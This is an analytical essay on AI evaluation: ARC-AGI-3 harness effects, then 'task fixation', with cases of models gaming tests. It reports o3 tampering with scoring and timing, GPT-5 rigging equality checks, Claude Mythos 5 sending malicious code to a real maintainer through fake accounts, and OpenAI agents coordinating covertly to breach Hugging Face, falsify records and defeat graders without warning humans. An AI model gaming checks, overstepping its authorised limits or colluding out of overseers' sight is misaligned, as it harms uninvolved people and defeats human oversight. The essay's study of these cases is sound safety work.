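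Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make in what order. One note recorded the turn, the player's coordinates, and that the player was facing west and carrying nothing. Models sometimes misdescribe their own thinking, but in the standard harness Astra depended on its notes to carry information from one move to the next, so they must have guided its play to some extent.

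### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

The two harnesses differ mainly in what they let a model remember. The standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries the model's visible reply into the next turn but discards its hidden reasoning, so the model loses any reasoning it doesn't include in the reply. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses the model developer's own memory features. It preserves the hidden reasoning and, when the record becomes too long, summarizes the older parts, a step known as compaction.

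OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) calls GPT-5.6 Sol's low score puzzling because the model had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics. Turning on retained reasoning and compaction tripled the score. In one public game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness, but Sol completed all six levels with these settings. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports the foundation's reply that it left out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. In September the foundation decided to publish both kinds of score.

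Its results for GPT-6 Astra cover six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning barely affected Astra's score. Astra could evidently work out nearly all the games, and its lower scores in the standard harness mostly reflect the information it lost between moves. The first row suggests that it lost something important besides hidden reasoning. With reasoning set to "none", there should have been little hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the score still rose by more than 60 points, perhaps because the model had a fuller record of what it had seen and done.

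The higher score better measures whether the system can learn an unfamiliar game, because the people in San Francisco did not have to write a note after every move and then forget everything else. The foundation keeps the standard harness partly because it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. That may be reasonable, but it doesn't allow a fair comparison with people unless they play under the same restriction. The lower score measures a narrower skill, choosing what to write down when notes are the model's main memory.

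A harness can also give a model a strategy, as well as memory. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes Schema, a harness that has a model write a game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. Schema raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 95.4% without changing the model's weights. But people devised the strategy, and the researchers reran games with low scores and counted the better result.

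Such strategies may not transfer. The foundation tried a harness from Duke University that raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. By contrast, preserved reasoning and compaction are general features that give no advice about how to play, so Astra worked out the games itself.

The choice of harness also affects which model appears to learn better. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results the foundation released on December 4. In the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, while the foundation's running table lists Fable at 97.7%.

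### Experience before the first move

Unlike Chollet's formula, the score does not account for what a player knew before the game began. Astra had a great deal of knowledge from its training, which may have included similar games. The foundation tries to discount preparation aimed at its test, but outsiders cannot inspect the companies' training data, and anyone can build new games modelled on the 25 public ones.

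Scores rose from under 1% to nearly 100% within six months of the public release, so the models may have had some targeted practice. But practice on similar games probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because the private games mostly work differently from the public ones, and AI models were also solving famous mathematics problems during the same months.

People bring experience to the games as well. Many participants had presumably played video games, and everyone has spent years watching objects move and collide. The results show that Astra, with all its preparation, needs less exposure to a new game than a person does, but not that it learns more efficiently over its whole history. By Chollet's measure it probably doesn't, because so much of its training bears on planning, geometry and games.

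Astra was efficient in moves but expensive to run. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid people about $13 per attempted game, plus bonuses. A model can save moves by using a lot of computation on each one. The gap in cost may not last, since the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling quickly.

### Work without a winning move

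Players of ARC-AGI-3 have to work out the goal themselves, but there always is one, and they see confirmation when they reach it. The same action in the same situation also always has the same effect. Most jobs have less clear goals and less predictable outcomes. Someone who plans a research project has to decide what would count as a good result, and may not learn for months whether that decision was right.

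The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that a senior researcher, Anson Ho, tried to hand his job over to AI the previous February, and that the AI failed at every task. The group then collected a larger set of tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Models had to gather the context they needed and use tools, and Epoch judged their work by the standards it applies to people. In October the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements.

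A newer round included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's overall index of AI capabilities. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A model can score 65% and still fall short of that standard because the scoring gives partial credit. For example, a chart with the right data but a misleading scale might meet most of the requirements and still be unpublishable.

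Freelance work shows a similar gap. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare an AI's work on each project with a paid professional's. When the test came out, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, about double Opus 4.8's score. Several newer models have since come out, so the best score may well be higher now.

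Research is even more open-ended. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but the method was not new to them, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

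These failures are not evidence that models learn less well than people in general, because the tests of work and research compare models with professionals. ARC-AGI-3 compares them with members of the public, and few of the people in the San Francisco testing centre could have designed a new training method or done a day's work to Epoch's standard.

A model that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis can reason well enough to plan a modest research project. It more likely fails at such projects because it has trouble judging when the work is good enough, since research has no test as clear as a proof checker or the result of a game. The overstated write-ups fit this explanation, as does the fact that professionals have usually had years of colleagues' corrections to learn from.

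### Learning that lasts

New employees also misjudge what their colleagues want, but after a few months they usually need less correction. A model with fixed weights can keep such lessons only in its context or in an external store. ARC-AGI-3 tests retention only over short periods. Players, whether human or AI, have to carry what they learned on one level into the next, but nobody checks whether playing thirty games makes the thirty-first easier or whether they remember anything a week later.

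Written records can nevertheless support a good deal of learning. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry for ARC Prize's 2026 competition that ran without internet access on a single graphics processor. Its agents tested guesses about a game in short bursts of moves, then saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files they could consult after earlier play had dropped out of the context. No weights were adjusted on the test games, yet the best entry scored 75.6% on the competition's public leaderboard.

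Notes of this kind are not the same as practice. An experienced doctor does not look up a rule for each patient, and often could not write down what makes one case look worrying. An agent with good notes might therefore come to resemble an experienced employee in work that people can describe, but improve less where the skill is hard to put into words.

Developers can train a later model on recordings of earlier work, which moves experience from the files into the weights, and Frieder's system saved its runs for this purpose. But the developers choose what the model practises and when, whereas a person learns while doing the job. A direct test would give a model and a new employee the same series of related jobs over several months and compare how much each improved. It should also check whether both kept their older skills, since a system that lost its skill at one job when it learned the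 next would not be learning as people do.

### Have the critics moved the standard?

People who think AI is already generally intelligent often complain that sceptics change the test whenever a machine passes it. The ARC series looks like an example. The winning entry in the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the original puzzles, and leading models now solve 98.5%. On ARC-AGI-2, the winning competition score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026. Now that models have mastered the third version too, the foundation plans to release a fourth in early 2027. *ARC-AGI-3* even calls the gap between AI and human-level AGI "definitionally a moving target".

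But the foundation's definition of AGI has changed less than its tests. It requires a system to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. No single set of games could show that a system meets this definition, and ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. It repeated this after Astra's success, noting that the games are closed-ended and much simpler than the real world. Passing a test can be necessary for general intelligence without being sufficient, so the foundation can write a harder one without contradicting itself.

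The critics' charge is stronger when applied to how the foundation used the results. When it published its data on human players, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." In April it also argued that models' limited ability to handle novel domains was a key reason they fell short. Within five months, a model was learning novel games from fewer moves than people needed. The foundation can still deny that Astra is an AGI, but it has lost one of its main pieces of evidence and should be less confident than it was in the spring. To its credit, it acknowledged that its prediction about efficiency was wrong.

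The fourth version may raise a harder problem. According to Faisal, it will focus on an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas, not just the application of known ones. The earlier versions were persuasive because ordinary people could do things that the best models could not. But most people seldom come up with an idea that is new to the world. If most people can't do the new tasks either, a model's failure would show that it falls short of inventors, but not that it learns less well than other people.

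## What is task fixation, and how does it differ from a lack of understanding?

A player of ARC-AGI-3 has to discover the goal. An agent at work is usually told the goal, but has to infer what it is for and what it must not do to reach it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) quotes a developer whose coding assistant faced failing tests and "just casually deleted my test file" instead of fixing the fault. Deleting the file removed the failures but defeated the purpose of the tests, which was to reveal faults.

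Task fixation means pursuing a task's stated or scored goal while disregarding the purpose and limits that a competent person would infer. The term is not an established technical one, and it describes an agent's behavior without explaining the cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar idea, attributing several break-ins by Claude models partly to "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task".

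Marcus took such behaviour as a sign that agents do not understand what people tell them. That is possible, but an agent might also understand and carry on anyway.

### Related terms

Task fixation often takes the form of reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the score's designers did not intend, but either can occur without the other. Suppose an agent repairs a program properly but deletes a colleague's files to free up disk space. This is fixation without reward hacking, because the repair is real and the score is deserved. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a reverse case, in which OpenAI tried to give its models a "Nerdy" personality. The reward system happened to favour answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins, so the models learned to mention them. This was an unintended way to score well, but it did not advance any task a user had set.

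Goal misgeneralisation happens when a system learns a goal that matched the intended one only in training. In a well-known experiment, researchers trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. Such a goal could cause task fixation. A model whose training rewarded finished tasks, and seldom penalised how it finished them, might learn to finish them by any means.

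Psychologists use "fixation" differently. Karl Duncker asked people to mount candles on a door, using a collection of objects that included tacks and small boxes. The solution is to tack the boxes to the door as shelves, but people found it much less often when the boxes had things in them. People who saw the boxes as containers overlooked their other uses, which Duncker called functional fixedness.

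Abraham Luchins studied a related problem, the Einstellung effect, in which practising one method keeps people from noticing a better one. He asked people to measure out an amount of water using three jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, they could get 100 by filling the second jar, then pouring from it to fill the first jar once and the third twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100). After several problems like this, they had to measure 20 with jars of 23, 49 and 3. The old method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but so does 23 − 3. Most people who had practised the long method kept using it, while people without the practice saw the short one. Many of those who had practised then got stuck measuring 25 with jars of 28, 76 and 3, where the old method gives 42 and only 28 − 3 works. Luchins had some people write "Don't be blind" on their papers, which helped some of them.

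Duncker's and Luchins's participants wanted the right result but overlooked a way to get it. Fixated agents, by contrast, are often very inventive about methods. One test in *ImpossibleBench* required a value to equal two different pieces of text, which no honest solution could achieve. GPT-5 used the flexibility that Duncker's participants lacked to satisfy the test, writing code that made the value count as equal to any text.

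### Three explanations and how to test them

An agent that acts in a fixated way may not have understood the purpose of the task. It may also have understood the purpose but not acted on it. Or it may have judged the forbidden route acceptable, perhaps because it thought the task was a game in which tricks are allowed.

The explanations predict different results when researchers question the agent or change what it has been told:

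| Explanation | Asked about the act separately | Given clearer facts about the purpose or the harm |
|---|---|---|
| It did not grasp the purpose | Describes the purpose wrongly or inconsistently | Behaves better |
| It grasped the purpose, but this did not govern its action | Says the act is wrong | Behaves much the same |
| It judged the route acceptable | Says the act is allowed, and gives reasons | Behaves better if the facts undermine those reasons |

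Questioning alone is weak evidence. A model may recognise a bad act when someone points it out, even if it had not considered the matter while working. It may also invent a justification afterwards, as people do. Changing the facts is more informative because it tests whether the model's behaviour depends on the reasons it gives.

### Gaming a score and disowning it

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found an early case in OpenAI's model o3. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which o3 had to write a fast program, and scoring software compared the program's output with the correct answer. o3's program found the answer the scoring software had already worked out and returned it instead of doing the calculation. It also interfered with the timing, so it seemed to finish almost instantly. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan fitted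 the user's intention, and o3 answered no every time.

On some other tasks, however, o3 consistently said its hacks were what the user wanted. So even a single model's hacks may need more than one explanation.

METR also varied the instructions on a different task, running o3 20 times with each version. According to the figures that Rogero reproduces, o3 planned a hack in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, and 95% when it was asked to use methods the designer probably intended. The rise to 95% is only three runs and could easily be chance, but asking for honest work did not produce a large improvement. When o3 was told that Alzheimer's researchers would use the results, it still planned a hack in 70% of runs. Uncertainty about what the user wanted cannot explain much of this hacking.

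Training may have taught o3 to give the score too much weight. Rogero describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 further to assume that users, developers and the grading program each had certain preferences. When these preferences conflicted, o3 favoured the grader's, more strongly at later stages of its training.

### When the tests contradict the instructions

To distinguish cheating from success, Zhong and colleagues changed the automatic tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. In one task the correct answer was 2, but the altered test accepted only 3. They told the models that the instructions took priority, so a model could pass only by cheating.

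GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on bugs in large software projects when one expected answer had been changed. It passed 54% when the tests also contradicted each other. On shorter, self-contained problems with one changed answer, it passed only 2.9%.

Clearer instructions greatly reduced cheating on the short problems. GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time when the tests contradicted themselves and the prompt did little more than tell the models to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. The strictest prompt told them to stop if a test was flawed, explain the flaw, and not tailor the code to pass it. With that prompt, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% to 1%, while o3's fell only to 33%. Much of GPT-5's cheating on these problems therefore seems to have come from uncertainty about which of two conflicting demands mattered more, an uncertainty that a human programmer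 might have shared.

On the large projects the strict prompt mattered less. GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time with it and 66% with a looser one. But the test harness worked against the prompt's instruction to stop, because it reported each failure and had the model continue. When Zhong and colleagues let models end the task by flagging it for a person, GPT-5's rate dropped from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Evidently GPT-5 and o3 could usually recognise that something was wrong.

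### Cheating by current models

Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, object that an obviously impossible task can leave an agent unsure what people expect, so it may treat the task as broken and try to repair it. Their own tasks appear possible, imply that the agent should do its own work, and contain a clue to a way of cheating. Finding the clue does not count as cheating unless the agent follows it to the answers.

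The nine agents compared in September 2026 had overall cheating scores from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7, with GPT-6 Astra at 47% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46%. Every task contained a planted temptation, so these are not everyday rates. The rates also varied widely by type of work. Fable 5.1 cheated in all the tasks that involved preparing client documents, but in only 2% of board games. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) likewise reports that a model's hacking in one setting does not predict its behaviour in another, so it is too simple to describe most models as "prone to cheating".

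One case almost exactly fits the idea of a purpose that does not govern action. Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess the model's abilities. After seven failed attempts, it found the location of a colleague's designs. It wrote that using them would misrepresent its abilities and that it "shouldn't look at or copy" them, but its next action was to open the file containing them.

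Other results suggest that models sometimes misjudge what is allowed. One chess task first asked agents to beat the best chess algorithms. When Phan and colleagues changed the prompt to ask agents to demonstrate their chess ability against other players, far fewer used a chess engine. In other tasks, adding "Don't cheat!" or a reminder to submit their own work often reduced cheating but did not eliminate it, and the own-work reminder raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's score. Luchins's "Don't be blind" also had only a partial effect, although his participants were overlooking a method rather than overstepping a limit as the agents were.

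The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, studied five models in security tests that allowed hacking only within set limits. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives cheating rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs each. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that when models were asked about their cheating, they called it wrong less than half the time. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead, but in many others it wrote nothing about the question. So o3's ten clear admissions are not typical.

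### The inquiry into Claude Mythos 5

AISI's most detailed evidence comes from an incident in July 2026, the same month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. As a security challenge, AISI had asked several models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had deliberately connected them to the internet and switched off the safeguards that normally restrict hacking. It had not told them to stay off the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

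AISI found that agents had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those runs to its model Claude Mythos 5, which made 43 attempts. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the challenge, then created several fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and AISI found no resulting harm.

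Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", so it might simply have mistaken them for characters in the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other break-ins by Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. A set-up error had connected them to the internet, so false information was at least part of the explanation in those cases.

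In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether a mistake explained the attack on the maintainer by replaying the run from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. They summarised the record up to that point, removed misleading words such as "persona" from the summary and added up to 16 clarifications. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and that the model was on the real internet. They then either asked Mythos 5 about the situation or let it continue, with another program simulating the responses so that nobody could be hurt.

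With about four clarifications, Mythos 5's responses described an attack as harmful and out of scope more than half the time. But adding clarifications did not lower its attack rate, and even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. If it had attacked only because it mistook a person for a character, correcting the mistake should have lowered the rate.

The researchers then added a section to the summary headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs. They were rightly concerned by those three runs, but the other 22 are just as informative because they show that Mythos 5 could usually follow a plain prohibition. That is hard to reconcile with the view that such agents cannot understand an order. But without a separate order, Mythos 5 failed to treat harm to an uninvolved person as a reason to stop, whereas a competent employee would have inferred that they should.

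The replay began when Mythos 5 had made its plan and was about to carry it out, so it tests whether information can stop an attack under way. Mythos 5 might never have started if it had seen the same facts at the beginning. The clarifications also appeared in a summary of Mythos 5's own earlier work, whereas a real user would normally put limits in the instructions.

### Reasons that follow the task

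Mythos 5 often gave reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated, but many were bad. For example, it noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and concluded that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. It also argued that a responsible exercise would never involve attacking a real stranger, so this stranger could not be real. That argument assumes the attack was part of the exercise, which is the point in question.

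Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of invalid justification, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Less capable Anthropic models used them less often, so a general lack of ability does not explain them. When the researchers repeated their question after each step of the task, Mythos 5 became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated, despite seeing no good evidence for it. The researchers call the pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task.

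This makes two of the explanations hard to tell apart. Mythos 5 sometimes judged the attack acceptable, but the task seems to have shaped that judgement rather than the other way round. In other runs, it may not have considered whether the attack was acceptable. Across the models that attacked, 11% to 57% of attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. The evidence relies heavily on what models write about themselves, which can be inaccurate, but the constant attack rate does not depend on those accounts.

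### Newer models

Other models also showed the gap between answers and actions seen in Mythos 5. In the replayed incident, six of seven models frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would harm a real person. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked. But the result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the models were asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

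Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 other simulated security challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Runs with an attempt | Main reason given when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
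| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The models' reasons for attacking or holding back matter as much as their attack rates. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 attacked, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it did not expect to succeed, so a more capable model with the same priorities might attack. GPT-6 Astra's rate is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, though its attacks were still outside its instructions.

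Anthropic's later models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that someone was testing their conduct, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. In *CheatBench*, agents that voiced such suspicions cheated no less than others, which is some reassurance. But the stakes in its tasks were much lower, and a model might behave well only in tests that look dangerous.

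### Knowing and acting in people

People also fail to act on what they know. In 1973 the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students to another building to give a talk, and had a man slump in a doorway along the way. About 63% of the students who had time to spare offered help, compared with 10% of those who had been told they were late. Some were going to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help an injured stranger, but the topic made no clear difference to whether they helped.

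Targets can have stronger effects. Under pressure to meet sales quotas, employees of the American bank Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts that customers may not have authorised. Those who invented customers' consent knew they did not have it. The term "motivated reasoning" also comes from human psychology, where it describes how people find arguments for what they already want to believe. Since people also fail to act on what they know, such a failure is no reason to call an intelligence unlike ours.

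The gap between understanding and action may be larger in Mythos 5 than in these human cases. Wells Fargo employees risked losing their jobs if they missed their quotas, while Mythos 5 faced nothing comparable. The theology students failed to help a stranger but did not try to harm one. Probably few people would attack a stranger's work to finish a practice exercise after reading repeatedly that the stranger was real and had nothing to do with the exercise.

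Few studies compare people and models directly. METR paid people more for higher scores on its tasks, and knew of only one who had hacked a task in the way models did. People had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, but METR rarely saw this. *ImpossibleBench* and *CheatBench* did not report results for people on the same tasks, so nobody knows how often programmers would tailor their code to a faulty test if they would otherwise keep failing it.

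Task fixation is worth distinguishing from a lack of understanding because the two call for different remedies. An agent that has missed the purpose of a task needs a better explanation. Explanations did not stop Mythos 5, which continued after 16 clarifications, whereas GPT-5 cheated far less once it had an accepted way to stop. Wells Fargo likewise reduced the pressure to cheat by dropping its sales quotas for branch staff after the scandal, which did not involve teaching them what consent means. Understanding could still be defined to include acting accordingly. By that definition, Mythos 5 did not understand that the maintainer was real, and the hurried students did not understand the parable.

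## What did OpenAI's agents do in July 2026, and what does it show?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets, by working together, which nobody had set them up to do. Claude Mythos 5 also attacked a stranger's project that month, but in separate runs. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how OpenAI's agents behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying about 1,300 transcripts, which record what each agent did and the reasoning it wrote along the way. OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day in August as theirs.

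### A test with impossible tasks

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures how well AI can exploit flaws in software. In each task, an agent has to use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it used any other method. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, so it could measure their full ability.

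Many of the tasks were impossible to solve as set. In one, the program discarded the output of the faulty code, so the fault could not reveal the flag. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI reports that its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other were among those 198.

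On July 7 OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days. OpenAI intended them to work alone and without internet access, but they all fetched software from the same internal store, where one agent could leave traces that others could see. On July 8 an agent that had concluded its task was impossible used the store to post a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13 about 1,200 agents had used the store as a message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files.

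OpenAI's models had been leaving each other notes during training since May, and one of the company's teams had noticed some of this by the end of that month. Security staff erased an earlier board when they rebuilt the store after an outage in early July, but the people in charge did not know the board existed.

### From the flag to the break-in

Within hours, agents on the new board had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without attacking the target program. They could have submitted it and passed, because OpenAI's grading software checked only the flag. But some agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and assumed the grader would also check how they had obtained the flag. So they looked for ways to make an illegitimate answer look legitimate, such as interfering with the grader or falsifying the record of their actions.

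An agent with a large remaining budget took over the first agent's notes and became the main organiser, handing out hundreds of assignments. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing but might help the others learn about the grader. One hesitated, writing that its "gut says don't throw away" its remaining budget. After another agent pressed it to keep its promise, it apparently went ahead.

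Some agents sought Hugging Face's private data because it might include earlier attempts at the test or clues to how the grader worked. On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online. Early the next day it found a way to extract private data, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join. More than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board took part, and about 700 did in total. Almost all of them ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

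Early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the attack's leading organisers, stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside the group shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. Over the next six days, agents also broke into one of OpenAI's own research clusters. A security alert on July 19 led the company to discover what the agents had been doing.

### What the agents were after

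When the agents attacked Hugging Face, most of them already had their flags, in many cases for days. But in its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and said they had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's database. Commentators repeated this explanation. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, for example, said the AI attacked Hugging Face because the company might have the answer key.

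To find out why agents joined, Wijk and colleagues had AI software classify the reasoning of 100 agents that did so during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| To reach the grader, its source code or information about it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain infrastructure or credentials for wider use | 66 |
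| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Because another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To get the target program reset | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The software had to assign each agent one main motive, and it classified about 60% as trying to understand the grader and about 30% as looking for solutions or records. The 30% figure is ambiguous because records of earlier attempts might also have shown how the grader worked. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

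OpenAI's August account still calls looking up solutions "a primary driver" of the incident. That may describe how the search began, since the first agent wanted to read another model's attempts at a similar test. But by the time hundreds of agents had joined, most already had an answer and were trying to get it accepted. OpenAI says this gained them nothing, because the check they were trying to defeat did not exist.

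### Doubts, vetoes and no warnings

Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside the limits of their task. One noted that the user had authorised an attack on the test's target server but not on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues checked between 10 and 30 transcripts for agents that thought the attack was an intended part of the test, and found none.

A few agents acted on their doubts. OpenAI quotes one that called the intrusion "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." Far more often, agents objected but carried on. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. When a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the paused agent welcomed this as authorisation, although no person had given any.

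The agents could also be oddly selective about what they objected to. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask politely for access, and asked the others to approve or veto the idea. Another agent vetoed the email as an attempt to manipulate a real person, and the first agent complied. The agent that objected seems to have been the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials and the first way to extract private data.

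No agent warned a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered doing so. One wrote that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Others wrote that they had no way of reaching anyone, but did not look for one. Some raised concerns on the message board instead, treating the other agents as the proper authority.

This evidence has limits. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, although that model had taken part in the attack. It made errors, often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and could have misled the investigators without their noticing. They could not question the main model because OpenAI had blocked access to it, and OpenAI restricted how much of the agents' reasoning they could quote. At least 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified,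 though every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test. The inquiry did not cover what happened after July 13, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or how the behaviour arose in training.

The sequence of events is more certain than the motives. The investigators traced nearly all of 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that sent them, and Hugging Face had detected the intrusion independently.

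### Obedient, or unable to obey?

*The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward, who denied that the system had gone rogue. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said, though he added that it had cheated. This fits the fact that the agents took their aim from their assignment and spent days on the grading of a test, not on an unrelated project.

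But OpenAI had asked the agents to get a flag in one particular way, and they wrote that they were breaking that condition. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said in the same article that breaking into another firm was plainly not an acceptable way to get the flag. Woodward spoke the day after OpenAI's first statement, when little was public about the message board. Nobody had asked the agents to organise themselves, or to sacrifice their own results for agents with different tasks. One agent wrote that the group had "diverged" from the original challenge.

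Higdon takes nearly the opposite view in *The Danger Isn’t That AI Is Too Smart* (2026), writing that AI is "not intelligent enough to follow basic instructions". In *Big Tech Is Turning Your Kids Into Idiots* (2026), Higdon describes language models as software that predicts patterns in text without understanding what the text means.

The agents made some foolish decisions. One announced that it would take a risky step unless another agent objected, and allowed about 40 seconds for objections. Others confidently predicted when their systems would restart and were wrong. Their biggest mistake, about the grader, was more reasonable, because the published version of ExploitGym does check how an agent obtained the flag.

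Higdon's reading is harder to reconcile with how the agents handled instructions. The agents could say what the rules were and how they were breaking them. They also followed many instructions from each other, such as waiting when told to hold and dropping the email when told not to send it. Hundreds of agents could hardly have divided up an attack between them if they could not follow instructions. Of the three explanations of a fixated act, the most likely for many of these agents is that they understood the limits but did not act on them. The agent that accepted "GO" as permission may instead have come to judge the route acceptable.

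### Plausible but not guided by norms

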